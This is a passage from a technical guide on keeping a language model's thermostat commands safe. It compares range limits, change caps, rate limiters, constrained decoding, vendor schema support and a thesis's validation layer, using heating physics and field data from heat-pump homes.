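The owner must also decide how manual changes affect the cumulative cap. If a resident raises the hallway from 20 to 23 °C by hand and the hour's change is still measured from 20 °C, the cap prevents the model from adding another degree when the resident asks. Restarting the count from 23 °C seems better, since the cap is meant to limit only the model's commands.

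### The gap between heating and cooling

A thermostat that can both heat and cool has two setpoints, and they constrain each other. If H is the heating setpoint, C the cooling setpoint and m the minimum gap between them, the rule is:

H + m ≤ C

While the temperature is between the heating and cooling setpoints, the system neither heats nor cools. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, call this range the zero energy band, because the room's temperature can drift within it without the system using energy for heating or cooling. If the heating setpoint were above the cooling setpoint, heating and cooling could work against each other.

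Matter's defaults are 20 °C for heating, 26 °C for cooling and a minimum gap of 2.5 °C, so the heating setpoint can rise to 23.5 °C before the gap rule has any effect. Above that, a thermostat following version 1.2 returns an error. Under the wording in Matter.js, it accepts a heating setpoint of 24 °C and raises the cooling setpoint to 26.5 °C to preserve the gap. A validation layer that checks only the number in the model's call would miss the change to the cooling setpoint. The code should calculate both resulting setpoints and check each against its own limits.

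A simpler method is to give heating and cooling setpoints separate ranges. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026) simulated eight houses in Morocco and let their controller choose heating setpoints from 15 to 23 °C and cooling setpoints from 23 to 30 °C. Heating can then never be set above cooling, but both can be set to 23 °C, so these ranges don't guarantee a minimum gap. Ending the heating range at 22 °C and starting the cooling range at 24.5 °C would guarantee a gap of 2.5 °C, but would forbid a heating setpoint of 23 °C even when cooling is set to 28 °C.

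### Slow rooms and short cycles

A room takes a long time to respond to its heating. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues give a simple heat balance:

C dT/dt = (T_out − T)/R + Q

In this equation C is the amount of heat needed to warm the room by one degree, R is the resistance of its walls and windows to heat flow, T and T_out are the indoor and outdoor temperatures, and Q is the heat from the heating system, people, appliances and the sun. After a sudden, lasting change in Q, the temperature moves towards its new level quickly at first and then more slowly. The share of the change completed after time t is:

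1 − e^(−t/τ)

The time constant, τ, equals R multiplied by C in this model. After one time constant, 63.2% of the change has happened.

Joo and Kim's test chamber has a time constant of about three hours. By the formula, a new supply-air setting would show only about 5% of its effect after ten minutes and 28% after an hour. A model that read the temperature after ten minutes could easily send a larger command, as if the first had been too weak. Once both commands took full effect, the room would be too warm. A home with radiators will have a different time constant, but the same mistake is possible. A waiting time or cumulative cap limits how far the temperature can overshoot.

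A higher setpoint may not warm the room faster. An ordinary on/off boiler runs the same way whether the setpoint is 21 or 24 °C, except that it stops later at 24 °C.

Moving a setpoint up and down causes a different problem for heat pumps and air conditioners, because it can make their compressors start and stop in short cycles. If the hallway is at 21 °C, a heating setpoint of 22 starts the compressor, 20 stops it and 22 starts it again. *Data-Backed Backup Heat Behavior* (Tudawe, King and colleagues) notes, in a discussion of oversized units, that short cycles reduce a heat pump's efficiency. A cap of 2 °C per change permits all these moves, and so does a cap on net displacement. A cap on total movement helps, as does a waiting time between changes or a minimum off time in the device, like the 300 seconds in ESPHome's sample configuration.

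### Backup heat in heat pumps

Raising the thermostat setting by a lot at once can be expensive in homes with heat pumps. Many heat pump systems also have electric resistance heaters, which work like a large toaster and turn on when the heat pump can't keep up. A resistance heater delivers at most one unit of heat per unit of electricity. Tudawe and colleagues report that heat pumps deliver two to three units in the mild winter weather that accounts for much of the heating in northern Illinois.

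The Building Science Education Solution Center's *Smart Thermostats and Dual Fuel Control* (2024), a set of teaching notes on a US Department of Energy site, explains that a sudden change in setpoint creates an artificially high demand for heat. A gas furnace burns more fuel to meet that demand, but a heat pump system may switch to its inefficient backup heat. Small or gradual changes can avoid the switch. Because of this risk, the department generally advises against ordinary programmable thermostats for heat pumps.

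The size of the change only roughly predicts whether the backup starts, because control systems usually compare the setpoint with the air temperature. In one method from the teaching notes, for heat pumps with a gas backup, the backup has its own setpoint 3 °F (about 1.7 °C) below the main one. Suppose such a system heated the hallway, with the air at 18.5 °C and the main setpoint at 20 °C. The backup's setpoint would be 18.3 °C, so the backup would stay off. If a model then raised the main setpoint by 1 °C, half the permitted 2 °C, the backup's setpoint would rise to 19.3 °C and the backup would start.

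Matter has a similar optional setting. When the heating setpoint exceeds the air temperature by more than a chosen threshold, the thermostat switches to its highest stage of heating. In the Matter.js example, the room is at 10 °C, the setpoint is 16 °C and the threshold is 2 °C, so the 6 °C gap triggers the highest stage immediately. The default threshold in version 1.2 is 25.5 °C, which a home would almost never reach, so the risk depends on what the installer chose. An owner who wants to avoid backup heat could limit how far the requested setpoint can exceed the measured temperature, and have the code raise the setpoint gradually as the room warms.

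Field data give an idea of the cost. Tudawe and colleagues monitored newly installed heat pumps in 34 Illinois homes between late 2024 and early 2026. One house cooled from about 74.5 °F by day to 71 °F at night, and its backup heaters ran mostly around 6 a.m., when the thermostat called for the daytime temperature again. These are the electricity figures for a year, compared with a model of the same house at a constant temperature:

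| Period | Used, with the lower night setting | Estimated, at constant temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Hours at the lower setting | 2,051 kWh | 2,656 kWh |
| Hours warming up again | 2,305 kWh | 1,353 kWh |
| All other heating | 5,875 kWh | 5,875 kWh |
| Total | 10,231 kWh | 9,884 kWh |

The warm-up used 952 kWh more than constant heating would have, which outweighed the 605 kWh saved at night. The net cost was about $52 a year. The estimate depends on how much heat the house is assumed to have needed. Under lower and higher assumptions, constant heating would have used between 11% less electricity and 4% more.

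That nightly difference was 3.5 °F (1.9 °C), so the hallway's 2 °C change cap would have allowed the whole morning increase in one command. Most of the homes in the trial also had little trouble of this kind. In 26 of the 33 with usable data, backup heaters supplied less than 5% of the heat, and only four showed a strong link between backup use and the morning warm-up.

Other evidence supports this but doesn't show how much a typical home would lose. *Energy savings through thermostat setback with residential heat pumps*, an older simulation for the Minneapolis climate, found that a heat pump can use more energy when the night setting is 5 °F or more below the daytime one. The Bonneville Power Administration, a US federal power agency, reports that lower night settings on centrally ducted heat pumps increased energy use and peak demand.

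Some thermostats avoid the jump by starting early. PNNL's *thermostat controls*, a guide from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, gives the example of a house that is at 62 °F during the day and should be at 68 °F by 5 p.m. The thermostat learns how long the house takes to warm up and starts the heat pump early enough for it to reach 68 °F on its own. A cap on changes doesn't by itself make the model start early. If the model waits until 5 p.m. and the cap permits only part of the rise, the house will still be cold when the residents get home.

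### Rate limiters

Control engineers limited sudden changes long before anyone connected a language model to a thermostat. A rate limiter accepts a distant target but moves towards it at no more than a fixed speed. If v is the maximum speed and Δt the time between updates, each update moves the setpoint towards the target by at most:

v·Δt

With a limit of 2 °C per hour, a call for 24 °C raises the hallway setpoint from 20 to 21 °C after half an hour, 22 °C after an hour and 24 °C after two. The limit doesn't cap the final temperature, so without a range limit, a call for 68 °C would keep raising the setpoint all day. The slow start gives a resident time to notice and cancel the command, but cancelling only stops the rise if it also clears the stored target.

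Some of Matter's lighting commands specify a rate, in steps per second, while others specify a transition time, in tenths of a second. A fixed rate limits the speed of every change, whereas a fixed transition time makes larger changes happen faster. The sender chooses the number in both cases, and a transition time of zero is valid, so neither field limits a language model unless separate code restricts the values the model may use.

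### Smoothing

Smoothing mixes each new request with the present value. The usual form is an exponential moving average, in which β is a number between 0 and 1:

new setpoint = (1 − β)·s + β·x

With β at 0.5, a request for 24 °C moves the hallway setpoint from 20 to 22 °C. If the controller repeats the request, the setpoint rises to 23 °C, then 23.5 °C, halving the remaining distance each time. Smoothing reduces the effect of a single stray value, but smoothing alone doesn't cap the setpoint. A request for 68 °C would still raise it from 20 to 44 °C.

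Applying the range limit first fixes this. Clipping 68 to 24 and then smoothing gives 22 °C, whereas smoothing and then clipping gives 24 °C. If every request and the present setpoint are within the range, their weighted average is too, and no single change can exceed β(U − L), which is 4 °C for the hallway.

*LLM-Steered Power Allocation for Parallel QPSK-AWGN Channels* (Wadayama, 2026) describes a simulated radio system in which a language model proposes a power budget every few seconds, and code clips it to a safe range and smooths it with β at 0.5. Smoothing suits this kind of controller because its frequent updates can soon make up the difference, but it suits a single household request badly. If a thermostat is set to 20 °C and someone asks once for 22 °C, smoothing would set it to 21 °C, and no further command would follow to raise it to 22 °C.

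### Projection

Projection replaces a forbidden command with the nearest permitted one. For a single setpoint, this is the same as clipping to the overlap of the intervals, so at 20 °C a call for 23 °C becomes 22 °C. The method is more useful when several numbers depend on each other. For a pair of setpoints, the code looks for the permitted H′ and C′ that make this sum as small as possible:

(H′ − H)² + (C′ − C)²

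Suppose a model sends 24 °C for both heating and cooling, and the minimum gap is 2.5 °C. The nearest permitted pair is 22.75 and 25.25 °C, if no other limit applies. The newer Matter rule would instead keep the heating setpoint at 24 °C, as requested, and move cooling to 26.5 °C. If the thermostat accepts only half-degree steps, the pairs 22.5 and 25 °C, and 23 and 25.5 °C, are equally near the request, so the programmer also needs a rule for ties.

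Projection leaves permitted commands unchanged, as *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, and guarantees that the result satisfies every rule in the calculation, but not that it meets any other condition. Similarly, *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model for Multi-Zone Variable-Air-Volume Control* (2026), which tests a language model on a building's dampers, valve and fan, notes that clipping prevents out-of-range commands but doesn't ensure comfort, ventilation or low energy use.

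Replacing an out-of-range request with the nearest allowed value also discards information. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this action aliasing, meaning that many different unsafe actions become the same safe one. This makes it harder for a controller to learn by trial and error, because a slightly unsafe action and a very unsafe one earn the same reward. In the hallway, requests for 23, 27 and 68 °C would all become 22 °C. The resident might have wanted 23 °C, while 68 °C is almost certainly a mistake about units, but the thermostat's setting alone would not show which temperature was requested.

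The order of the calculations matters here too. Wadayama's code raises each radio channel's power to a small minimum and then scales all the channels down to fit the total power budget, which can push some back below the minimum. The effect is negligible in that system, but a similar error could matter on a thermostat. Suppose the cooling setpoint can't exceed 26 °C and must be at least 2.5 °C above the heating setpoint. If both setpoints are 24 °C, code that clips each to its range and then raises the cooling setpoint to enforce the gap would set it to 26.5 °C, which is above the limit. The code should either find the nearest pair of setpoints that satisfies all the rules together or check every rule again at the end.

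## Limits in the prompt and in the tool's inputs

A temperature limit, such as 16 to 24 °C, can apply as the model writes its command. A developer can state the range in the prompt, or put it in the tool's schema so that the model can't write a temperature outside it. The developer can also design the tool to accept only words such as "warmer" instead of temperatures.

### Stating the range in words

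The prompts in HomeBench, a large benchmark of valid and impossible household requests, give a range beside each adjustable setting. *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* prints an example in which the bedroom heating is set to 22, with a range of 16 to 30. Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* also gives a range for a smart light's brightness, but the 0 to 100 scale appears only in the accompanying description, and the schema requires only a whole number. When the user asks for "a romantic level", the model returns a brightness of 25 and a warm colour. The sample function that receives the call doesn't check the number.

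A stated range helps the model because it shows the device's scale. "Half brightness" is 50 on a scale from 0 to 100 but about 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. A range of 16 to 30 suggests that the heating uses Celsius, so the model has a reason to convert 68 °F to 20 °C. The range also lets the model explain to a resident why it won't set the heating to 35 °C.

However, words in a prompt only make some answers more likely than others. Suppose a stated range reduced out-of-range commands to one in 1,000. A household that sent 20 commands a day would still get about seven of them a year:

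20 × 365 × 0.001 = 7.3

*HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gave the models the same device information in every test, so it can't show how much a stated range helps. Its results do show how unreliably models can follow a written rule. The models were supposed to answer "error_input" whenever a request was impossible. Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters gave that answer to none of the 6,765 impossible requests for a single device, and to 14% of them when the prompt included four worked examples. GPT-4o gave it to 79% without the examples and 87% with them.

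Even a newer model can follow a prompt correctly one time and incorrectly the next. *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* ran an unpruned Qwen3.6 model three times on HomeBench, with random sampling. For valid requests that needed several actions, 24.1% of the results were right in some runs and wrong in others.

The wording of the limit matters too. The HomeBench prompt gives the device's own range, which would allow 27 °C in a hallway whose owner wants at most 24 °C. It includes an instruction for a missing device, but none for a value outside the range. A clearer instruction for the hallway might be "16 to 24 °C; if the resident asks for more, explain the limit and don't call the tool".

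### How constrained decoding works

A schema can state the same range in a form that a program can enforce:

```json
"temperature": {
  "type": "number",
  "minimum": 16,
  "maximum": 24
}
```

Constrained decoding applies the schema to each piece of text as the model produces it. LLGuidance's *llg go brrr*, which explains an open-source library from Microsoft Research, describes these steps:

1. The library converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which texts are valid.
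2. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which typically has between 32,000 and 256,000 entries.
3. The library works out which tokens could come next without breaking the grammar. The resulting list of allowed and forbidden tokens is called a mask.
4. The program sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and picks one of the remaining tokens.
5. The library notes the chosen token, and the process repeats from step 2 until the command is complete.

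The program could instead pick a token, check it, and pick again if it was invalid. That gives the same result, but in the worst case the program would have to try almost the whole vocabulary. LLGuidance computes a mask in about 50 microseconds on average and can do so on the main processor while the graphics card runs the model, so masking adds almost no delay.

The mask works on text, so the library has to turn a numerical range into a pattern of digits. LLGuidance's pattern for an unrestricted number allows a minus sign and any quantity of digits, so both −2 and 68 would fit. For a range of 16 to 24 °C in half-degree steps, the permitted digits depend on what the model has already written:

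| Written so far | What may come next |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 or 2 |
| 1 | 6, 7, 8 or 9 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 |
| Any whole number from 16 to 23 | A decimal point, or the end of the number |
| Any whole number from 16 to 23, and a decimal point | 0 or 5 |
| 24 | A decimal point, or the end of the number |
| 24 and a decimal point | 0 |

Programmers write such a pattern as a regular expression, a compact notation for sets of texts:

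`(1[6-9]|2[0-3])(\.[05])?|24(\.0)?`

Square brackets list the permitted digits, a vertical bar means "or", and a question mark makes the preceding part optional. The pattern matches all 17 of the hallway's half-degree settings and no other temperature. The model can't stop after writing "2", because 2 °C is out of range, and it can't begin with a minus sign or a 6.

Some models write a two-digit number as a single token. The library then checks the whole token, so it allows "24" or "2" to come first but not "68" or "240".

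### Which vendors enforce a minimum and maximum

Vendors differ in how they treat a numerical range in a schema. The table below draws on developer documentation from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each titled *Structured outputs*, and on Apple's developer talk *Deep dive into the Foundation Models framework*, which is about the language model built into Apple's devices.

| Vendor | Accepts a minimum and maximum? | Enforces them during generation? |
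|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, except for fine-tuned models | Yes |
| Anthropic | No, it returns an error | No, but it can enforce a list of permitted numbers |
| Google (Gemini) | Yes | Not clear |
| Apple (on-device model) | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI also supports a "multipleOf" rule, which can enforce half-degree steps. Fine-tuned models, which a developer has trained further on their own examples, can follow a schema, but not one with a minimum, a maximum or a step. This could matter to a company that trains a model on its customers' commands.

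A developer who uses Anthropic's programming tools may never see the error, because most of these tools remove the minimum and maximum from the schema and add them to the argument's description. The range then becomes a written instruction again, though some of the tools also check the finished response against the original range. To enforce the range during generation, a developer can list the hallway's 17 settings individually, because Anthropic allows lists of numbers.

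Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* announced support for minimum and maximum values. Google's guide also lists both as supported and says responses will follow the schema. But it doesn't explain whether Gemini blocks out-of-range numbers during generation, and it advises developers to "always validate values" in their own code. Google Cloud's *Structured output* suggests using fewer of these limits when a schema is too complex for the system to accept, which hints that they affect generation.

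dottxt's *Provider Comparison*, which a competing company last checked in February 2026, reports that Gemini silently ignores rules it doesn't support, and lists "multipleOf" among those. A developer might therefore believe that a half-degree step was in force when it wasn't. It would be sensible to test any limit on Gemini with requests that ought to break it.

Apple promises most clearly that a value will stay within the developer's range. In its talk, Apple says that constrained decoding guarantees this, and that the same method applies to a tool's arguments. Apple's *Generating Swift data structures with guided generation* gives an example with whole numbers from 0 to 20, and its *Guided Generation*, a manual for Python programmers, gives one with decimals from 1.0 to 5.0. A range of 16.0 to 24.0 °C should work the same way.

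Households that run a model on their own hardware can use constrained decoding too. The *GBNF Guide* for llama.cpp, a popular open-source program for running models locally, includes a schema that limits a person's age to whole numbers from 0 to 150.

OpenAI and Anthropic both warn that, despite these guarantees, a response may not match the schema if the model refuses the request or reaches its maximum length. The program should discard an incomplete command rather than try to repair it, since a repair could turn an unfinished "24" into 2 °C.

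### When the model has to write a permitted number

Suppose an American guest says "make it 68", and the model would normally copy the number into the command. With a range of 16 to 24 °C in the schema, it can't. If the model writes one digit at a time, it might give the first digit these probabilities:

| First digit | Before the mask | After the mask |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.96 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.75 |
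| 2 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

The program divides each remaining probability by their total, 0.04, so that they add up to 1 again. The setting now has a 75% chance of being between 16 and 19.5 °C. The guest wanted 68 °F, which is 20 °C, so the hallway would probably end up too cold. Clipping 68 to the nearest permitted value would give 24 °C, which is too warm but predictable.

The mask also prevents later checks from catching the mistake. A validation layer that receives 68 can reject it or infer that the guest probably meant Fahrenheit. But 18 would pass, because 18 °C is within the range and within 2 °C of the current setpoint. OpenAI similarly warns that when a request is unrelated to the schema, the model may invent values to fill it.

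Stating the range and unit in the prompt as well makes this less likely, because the model can convert the temperature before it starts writing the number. Some vendors do part of this automatically. Apple adds details of the required format to the prompt, and Anthropic adds an instruction explaining that format.

A separate argument for the unit would help too. The model could then write "F" and 68, and ordinary code would convert them to 20 °C. The schema could allow 16 to 24 for Celsius and 61 to 75 for Fahrenheit. OpenAI and Apple generate arguments in the order the developer lists them, so the unit should come first, where it can influence the number.

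The schema should also let the model leave the temperature out. OpenAI requires the model to fill in every argument but allows "null", meaning no value. The developer can tell the model to choose "null" when no permitted temperature suits the request, and the program can then leave the thermostat unchanged.

A tight range in the schema adds little protection if a validation layer checks every command. It prevents some failed calls and retries, but it also hides errors such as a setting of 68, which was probably meant as Fahrenheit. A developer might therefore leave the schema's range wide, perhaps 0 to 100, and let the validation layer enforce 16 to 24 °C.

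### Limits that depend on the present setpoint

A change cap is harder to put in a schema because the permitted range depends on the current setpoint. The program would have to read the setpoint and build a new schema before each request. Apple's tools can create a schema while an app is running. With Anthropic's models, a new schema delays the first request that uses it, but the system then stores the prepared grammar for 24 hours after its last use.

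The limit also depends on when the program updates the schema. If the hallway setpoint starts at 20 °C and the program keeps the range at 18 to 22 °C throughout a request, even ten commands can't raise the setpoint above 22 °C. If the program builds a new schema after every command, the range moves up with the setpoint, and two commands can raise it to 24 °C. Capping the total change over an hour still requires code that records earlier requests.

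### Letting fixed code choose the size

When a resident says "a bit warmer", the model can report which way to move the setting and roughly how far, instead of choosing a temperature. Ordinary code can then calculate the new setting.

Google's smart home platform has a command like this. Google's *Smart Home TemperatureSetting Trait Schema* lists three ways to express a new target for a thermostat:

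| Type of command | Google's example | Value sent |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute temperature | "Set the device temperature to 22 degrees" | 22 |
| Change in degrees | "Increase temperature 5 degrees" | 5 |
| Change by weight | "Decrease the temperature a lot" | −5 |

The weight is a whole number that represents an ambiguous change, from a small one such as "Turn down a little" to a large one such as "A lot warmer". It isn't a number of degrees, and Google doesn't specify how to convert it, so the device maker has to decide. For the hallway thermostat, the rule might be:

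new setpoint = present setpoint + 0.4 × weight

A weight of −5 would then lower the thermostat from 20 to 18 °C, which is the most the change cap allows. The code would still need to round the result to the nearest half degree and apply the range limit.

Google reserves the two relative commands for devices that can receive instructions but can't report their state. This is probably because the platform can read an ordinary thermostat's setpoint and calculate the new temperature itself. A device that can't report its setpoint has to do that calculation itself, since no other program has the starting value.

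A developer can offer a language model a similar tool that uses words:

```json
{
  "tool": "adjust_temperature",
  "arguments": {
    "device": "hallway_thermostat",
    "direction": "warmer",
    "amount": "a little"
  }
}
```

The code might count "a little" as 0.5 °C, "somewhat" as 1 °C and "a lot" as 2 °C. With two directions and three amounts, the model can make only six changes. If it responds to "it's a bit chilly in here" with "a lot" instead of "a little", a hallway set to 20 °C goes to 22 °C rather than 20.5 °C. One command can't raise it to 24 °C, which could happen if the model chose the number.

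All four vendors let developers restrict an argument to a list of words, including Anthropic, which doesn't accept numerical ranges. Anthropic warns that its models may change the capitalisation, so the code should treat "A little" and "a little" as the same.

Short lists of words might suit small models particularly well, since pruning did less damage to argument names, which also come from a short list, than to values. But this is a guess, because the pruning experiments didn't include words in place of temperatures.

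### What each kind of argument prevents

Absolute temperatures, changes in degrees and words each prevent some errors and allow others:

| Situation | Absolute temperature | Change in degrees | Direction and amount in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has an out-of-date setpoint | "A degree warmer" can produce the wrong target | Code adds one degree to the real setpoint | Code adds the change to the real setpoint |
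| The model confuses a change with a target | "Down two" can become 2 °C | "Set it to 21" can become a rise of 21 °C | Not possible |
| The model confuses Fahrenheit with Celsius | 68 °F can become 68 °C | A change of 2 °F can become 2 °C | Not possible |
| The model reverses the direction | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| The model picks the wrong thermostat | Possible | Possible | Possible |
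| The same command runs twice | No further change | The setpoint moves twice | The setpoint moves twice |
| The resident asks for exactly 21.5 °C | One command | The model must subtract the present setpoint | May need several commands |

If the tool takes a change in degrees as its input, the model has less arithmetic to do when the resident asks for a change, but more when the resident names a temperature. To get from 18.5 to 21.5 °C, for example, the model has to calculate a rise of 3 °C. If it calculates from an out-of-date setpoint, it makes the same sort of error that the relative command was supposed to prevent.

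Percentages can also be ambiguous. One HomeBench instruction is to decrease a light's brightness "by 43 percent". If the light is at 65, that could mean subtracting 43 points, which leaves 22, or removing 43% of the current brightness, which leaves about 37. A tool that accepts relative changes should specify which calculation it uses.

Using words instead of numbers prevents most numerical mistakes but rules out many precise requests. From 20 °C, the six changes lead to 18, 19, 19.5, 20.5, 21 or 22 °C. A resident who wants 21.5 °C would need two commands, such as "somewhat warmer" and "a little warmer". The fixed sizes may also not suit some people, though residents can learn what "a little" does, and the owner can change it.

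A developer can offer both tools, with the absolute one meant for requests that include a temperature. "Set it to 21.5" then takes one command again. But the model could still choose the absolute tool for "a bit chilly", so the code needs to apply the range limit and change cap to both tools.

### Home Assistant scripts as narrow tools

A Home Assistant user can build a tool like this without writing a program. A script in Home Assistant is a stored sequence of actions, and *Exposing scripts to LLM conversation agents* explains how to offer one to a language model. The user makes the script available to the voice assistant and adds a description, which the model uses to decide when to call it. The script can have no inputs, or it can have input fields, each with a description of up to 128 characters. A script called "warm the hallway a little" could raise the hallway thermostat by 0.5 °C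 and do nothing else.

A script can still let the model choose both the device and the setting. In *Assist with official openai integration cannot parse parameters to custom intents*, a thread on Home Assistant's forum, a user shares a script that takes the name of any heating device and a temperature. The temperature field's description gives the range as "between 0 and 30", but the script passes the number on without checking it, so the limit is again only an instruction in words.

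Another user in the thread had trouble with a script that set a ventilation system's airflow to a value between 0 and 200. One suggested fix would have treated any unreadable value as 0. That avoids an error message, but it could shut off the airflow when the model makes a formatting mistake. Leaving the airflow unchanged would be a safer default.

A narrow script protects the thermostat only if the model has no other way to change it. If a standard tool can still set the hallway temperature, the model may use that instead, so the owner should remove the model's direct access to the thermostat and leave only the script. This becomes tedious with many devices, and Home Assistant warns users not to offer a model more than 128 scripts and tools in total.

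### Commands that run twice

The model can also repeat a relative command, even when the connection is reliable. The user who shared the thermostat script found that Home Assistant reported success whenever a script ran, whether or not it had worked. Home Assistant's guide warns that a model may assume that a script has failed if it returns no response. If the model then calls "warm the hallway a little" again, the thermostat setting rises by a full degree instead of half a degree.

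The guide recommends ending each script with a message that describes what happened. For the hallway, the message could be "The setpoint was 20 °C and is now 20.5 °C", which confirms the change so the model doesn't need to repeat it.

If each command has a unique identification number, the program can ignore a second copy caused by the connection. Gemini 3 models, for instance, attach such a number to every tool call. This doesn't help if the model sends the same command again in a new call, because the new call has a new number. A waiting time between commands would help in that case.

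## Checks between the model and the device

A validation layer checks each command after the model writes it, so it can read the thermostat first and cap the size of a change more easily than a schema can. Hewitt's gatekeeper is a useful example because the thesis includes the gatekeeper's rules and reports how often they blocked a command.

### The gatekeeper's rules

Hewitt drew on a 2024 proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues for guaranteed safe AI, which combines a model of the world, a specification of what is safe and a verifier. In the home, the world model is a list of devices with their present settings, the specification is a list of permitted values, and the verifier is a Python program. One file holds both lists.

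The file for the largest test home covers 24 devices. Some attributes have a list of options, such as "locked" and "unlocked" for a door. Others have a numerical range:

| Attribute | Permitted values | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature of the heating or air conditioning | 14 to 35 °C | 0.5 °C |
| Humidity set on the humidifier | 25 to 80% | 1% |
| Brightness of a light | 0 to 100% | 1% |
| Television channel | 1 to 50 | 1 |
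| Coffee to brew | 1 to 10 cups | 1 cup |

The program checks each change in this order:

1. It looks for the device in the file, and rejects the change if the device isn't there.
2. It looks for the attribute under that device, and rejects the change if the attribute isn't there.
3. If the attribute has a list of options, the new value must be one of them.
4. If the attribute has a range, the new value must lie within it and fit the step.

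Free text, such as a film title, passes unchecked because only the streaming service can verify that the film exists. The file also has no rule for the alarm clock's time, so an alarm for 25:00 would apparently pass too.

Someone has to write these rules by hand and anticipate the words the model will use. The file lists "gray" and "grey" as separate colours, and "disney", "disney+" and "disney_plus" as separate television services. Hewitt expects the work to grow with the number of devices, and thinks the present version is best suited to small and medium-sized homes.

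The rules limit the value a call can set, but not how much it can change the current setting. The file lists the heating's current setting as 17 °C, so a call for 35 °C would pass even though it would raise the setting by 18 °C. Limiting the size of a change would take one more comparison, since the file already contains the current setting, but the check would be reliable only if that record matched the real thermostat.

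A minimum of 14 °C doesn't guarantee a warm house, because "off" is also a permitted option for the heating. A model can turn the heating off on a freezing night without breaking any rule.

### Commands that are only partly valid

One command can contain several changes. The gatekeeper checks each separately, so it can approve some and block others, even on the same device. If a model's command sets the heating to 21 °C and includes an invented "cosiness" setting, the gatekeeper blocks the invented setting but the temperature still changes.

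This is usually convenient, but it can go wrong. When a user asked Hewitt's assistant to pause the smart speaker, the model sent "on", a volume, a channel, a music service, "jazz" and an invented attribute called "pause". The rules reject only "pause". The home's description lists the speaker as off, so the approved changes would have turned on the music that the user wanted to pause.

According to Google's *Smart Home Thermostat Guide*, the request "Set the heat to 72" produces a command to change the mode and then one to set the temperature. If the thermostat is off and a check rejects the new temperature, the heating might still come on at its old setpoint.

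Accepting all the changes or none is safer than approving each one separately when settings depend on each other. For example, a thermostat might have a heating setpoint of 20 °C and a cooling setpoint of 24 °C, which must stay at least 2.5 °C apart. If a model sends 23 °C for heating and 33 °C for cooling, and the cooling limit is 32 °C, approving only the heating change would leave a gap of 1 °C. Matter has a procedure for groups of changes. According to the Matter wording reproduced in Matter.js, a thermostat holds edits to its stored presets until a program asks it to commit them, and runs further checks when it receives that request.

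### The test with recorded commands

To test the whole assistant, Hewitt played 390 recorded commands through a laptop's speakers to a desk unit 40 cm from the screen. The room was quiet, but many recordings had music, television or household activity in the background. The program logged each stage, from the transcript to the device update, and restored the home's original settings before the next command. Small lights and a display stood in for the appliances, so the test measured commands, not room temperatures.

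Hewitt ran the test with two sizes of Qwen2.5, with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters:

| Result | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Model chose the right device | 82.82% | 89.23% |
| Model chose the right device and value | 72.05% | 78.46% |
| Gatekeeper blocked at least part of the command | 7.69% | 9.23% |
| Final changes were correct | 80.77% | 82.05% |
| Time from the end of the recording to the device update | 1.98 s | 2.71 s |

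The times include the desk unit's one-second wait for silence. Hewitt describes the delay the gatekeeper adds as minimal, which is plausible because it does only a few look-ups and comparisons.

The gatekeeper intervened slightly more often with the larger model, which Hewitt takes as a possible sign that invented settings and other errors don't decrease with model size. The evidence for this is weak. The gatekeeper intervened on 36 commands from the larger model and 30 from the smaller one, but the larger model also tried to change something more often, in 314 cases compared with 287. The gatekeeper therefore intervened in 11.5% of the larger model's attempts and 10.5% of the smaller model's.

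Hewitt sorted the larger model's blocked commands by type:

| Reason for blocking | Commands | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Option not in the list | 16 | Setting a window to "locked" when it can only be "open" or "closed" |
| Attribute that doesn't exist | 12 | Setting "pause" on the smart speaker |
| Number out of range | 5 | Setting the air conditioning to 95 °C |
| Device that doesn't exist | 2 | Opening a guest room window that the home doesn't have |

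These add up to 35 commands, or 9.0% of the 390, but the 9.23% rate in the results corresponds to 36. The difference of one command doesn't matter in practice. The thesis's conclusions round the figure to 10%.

### How much the gatekeeper prevented

Most of the blocked commands, such as locking a window that has no lock or opening a device that doesn't exist, would probably have done nothing anyway. The gatekeeper was still useful in these cases, because the assistant would otherwise have recorded the window as locked and put that false information in its next prompt.

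Only the five out-of-range numbers look like commands a range limit is meant to stop, and at least one of them, the 95 for the air conditioning, came from the speaker rather than the model. The request to open the guest room window, which the home didn't have, also came from the speaker. Hewitt developed a grammar, a set of rules for generating sentences, to produce commands for the recordings, which may explain these odd requests. Residents who know their own homes might make fewer of them, so the interception rate could be lower in ordinary use.

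The final success rate also needs careful interpretation. Hewitt wrote down the correct changes for each command, then removed any that the gatekeeper's rules forbade. The expected result of the request for 95 °C therefore became no change, and blocking the command counted as a success.

This is a fair way to check that the parts of the assistant work together, but it can't detect rules that are too strict. If the file wrongly limited heating to 18 °C, the expected result of a request for 21 °C would also be no change, so refusing it would count as correct. A file that blocked everything would score 100%. The 82.05% therefore doesn't measure how many reasonable requests the rules block.

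After the check, the larger model's final changes were still wrong for 70 of the 390 commands. The assistant either failed to make a change somebody wanted or made a permitted change that nobody wanted. The gatekeeper would also allow the earlier response that unlocked the garage while supposedly guarding the home, because "unlocked" is one of the lock's two options.

A fixed safety check guarantees a limit for very little effort, which is a better argument for having one than the interceptions Hewitt cites. No wording of a request can make this program accept 95 °C, as long as every command goes through it and nobody changes the file. The test also estimates how often the rules apply, at least for small models and recorded commands.

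### What to do with a call for 68 °C

When a command breaks a rule, the program still has to handle it. In the earlier example, an American guest says "make it 68" in the hallway, where the setpoint is 20 °C, and the model might send 68 to the Celsius thermostat.

**Rejection** leaves the thermostat at 20 °C. That happens to equal 68 °F, so the guest gets the right temperature. A guest who wanted 72 °F (about 22 °C) would get no change.

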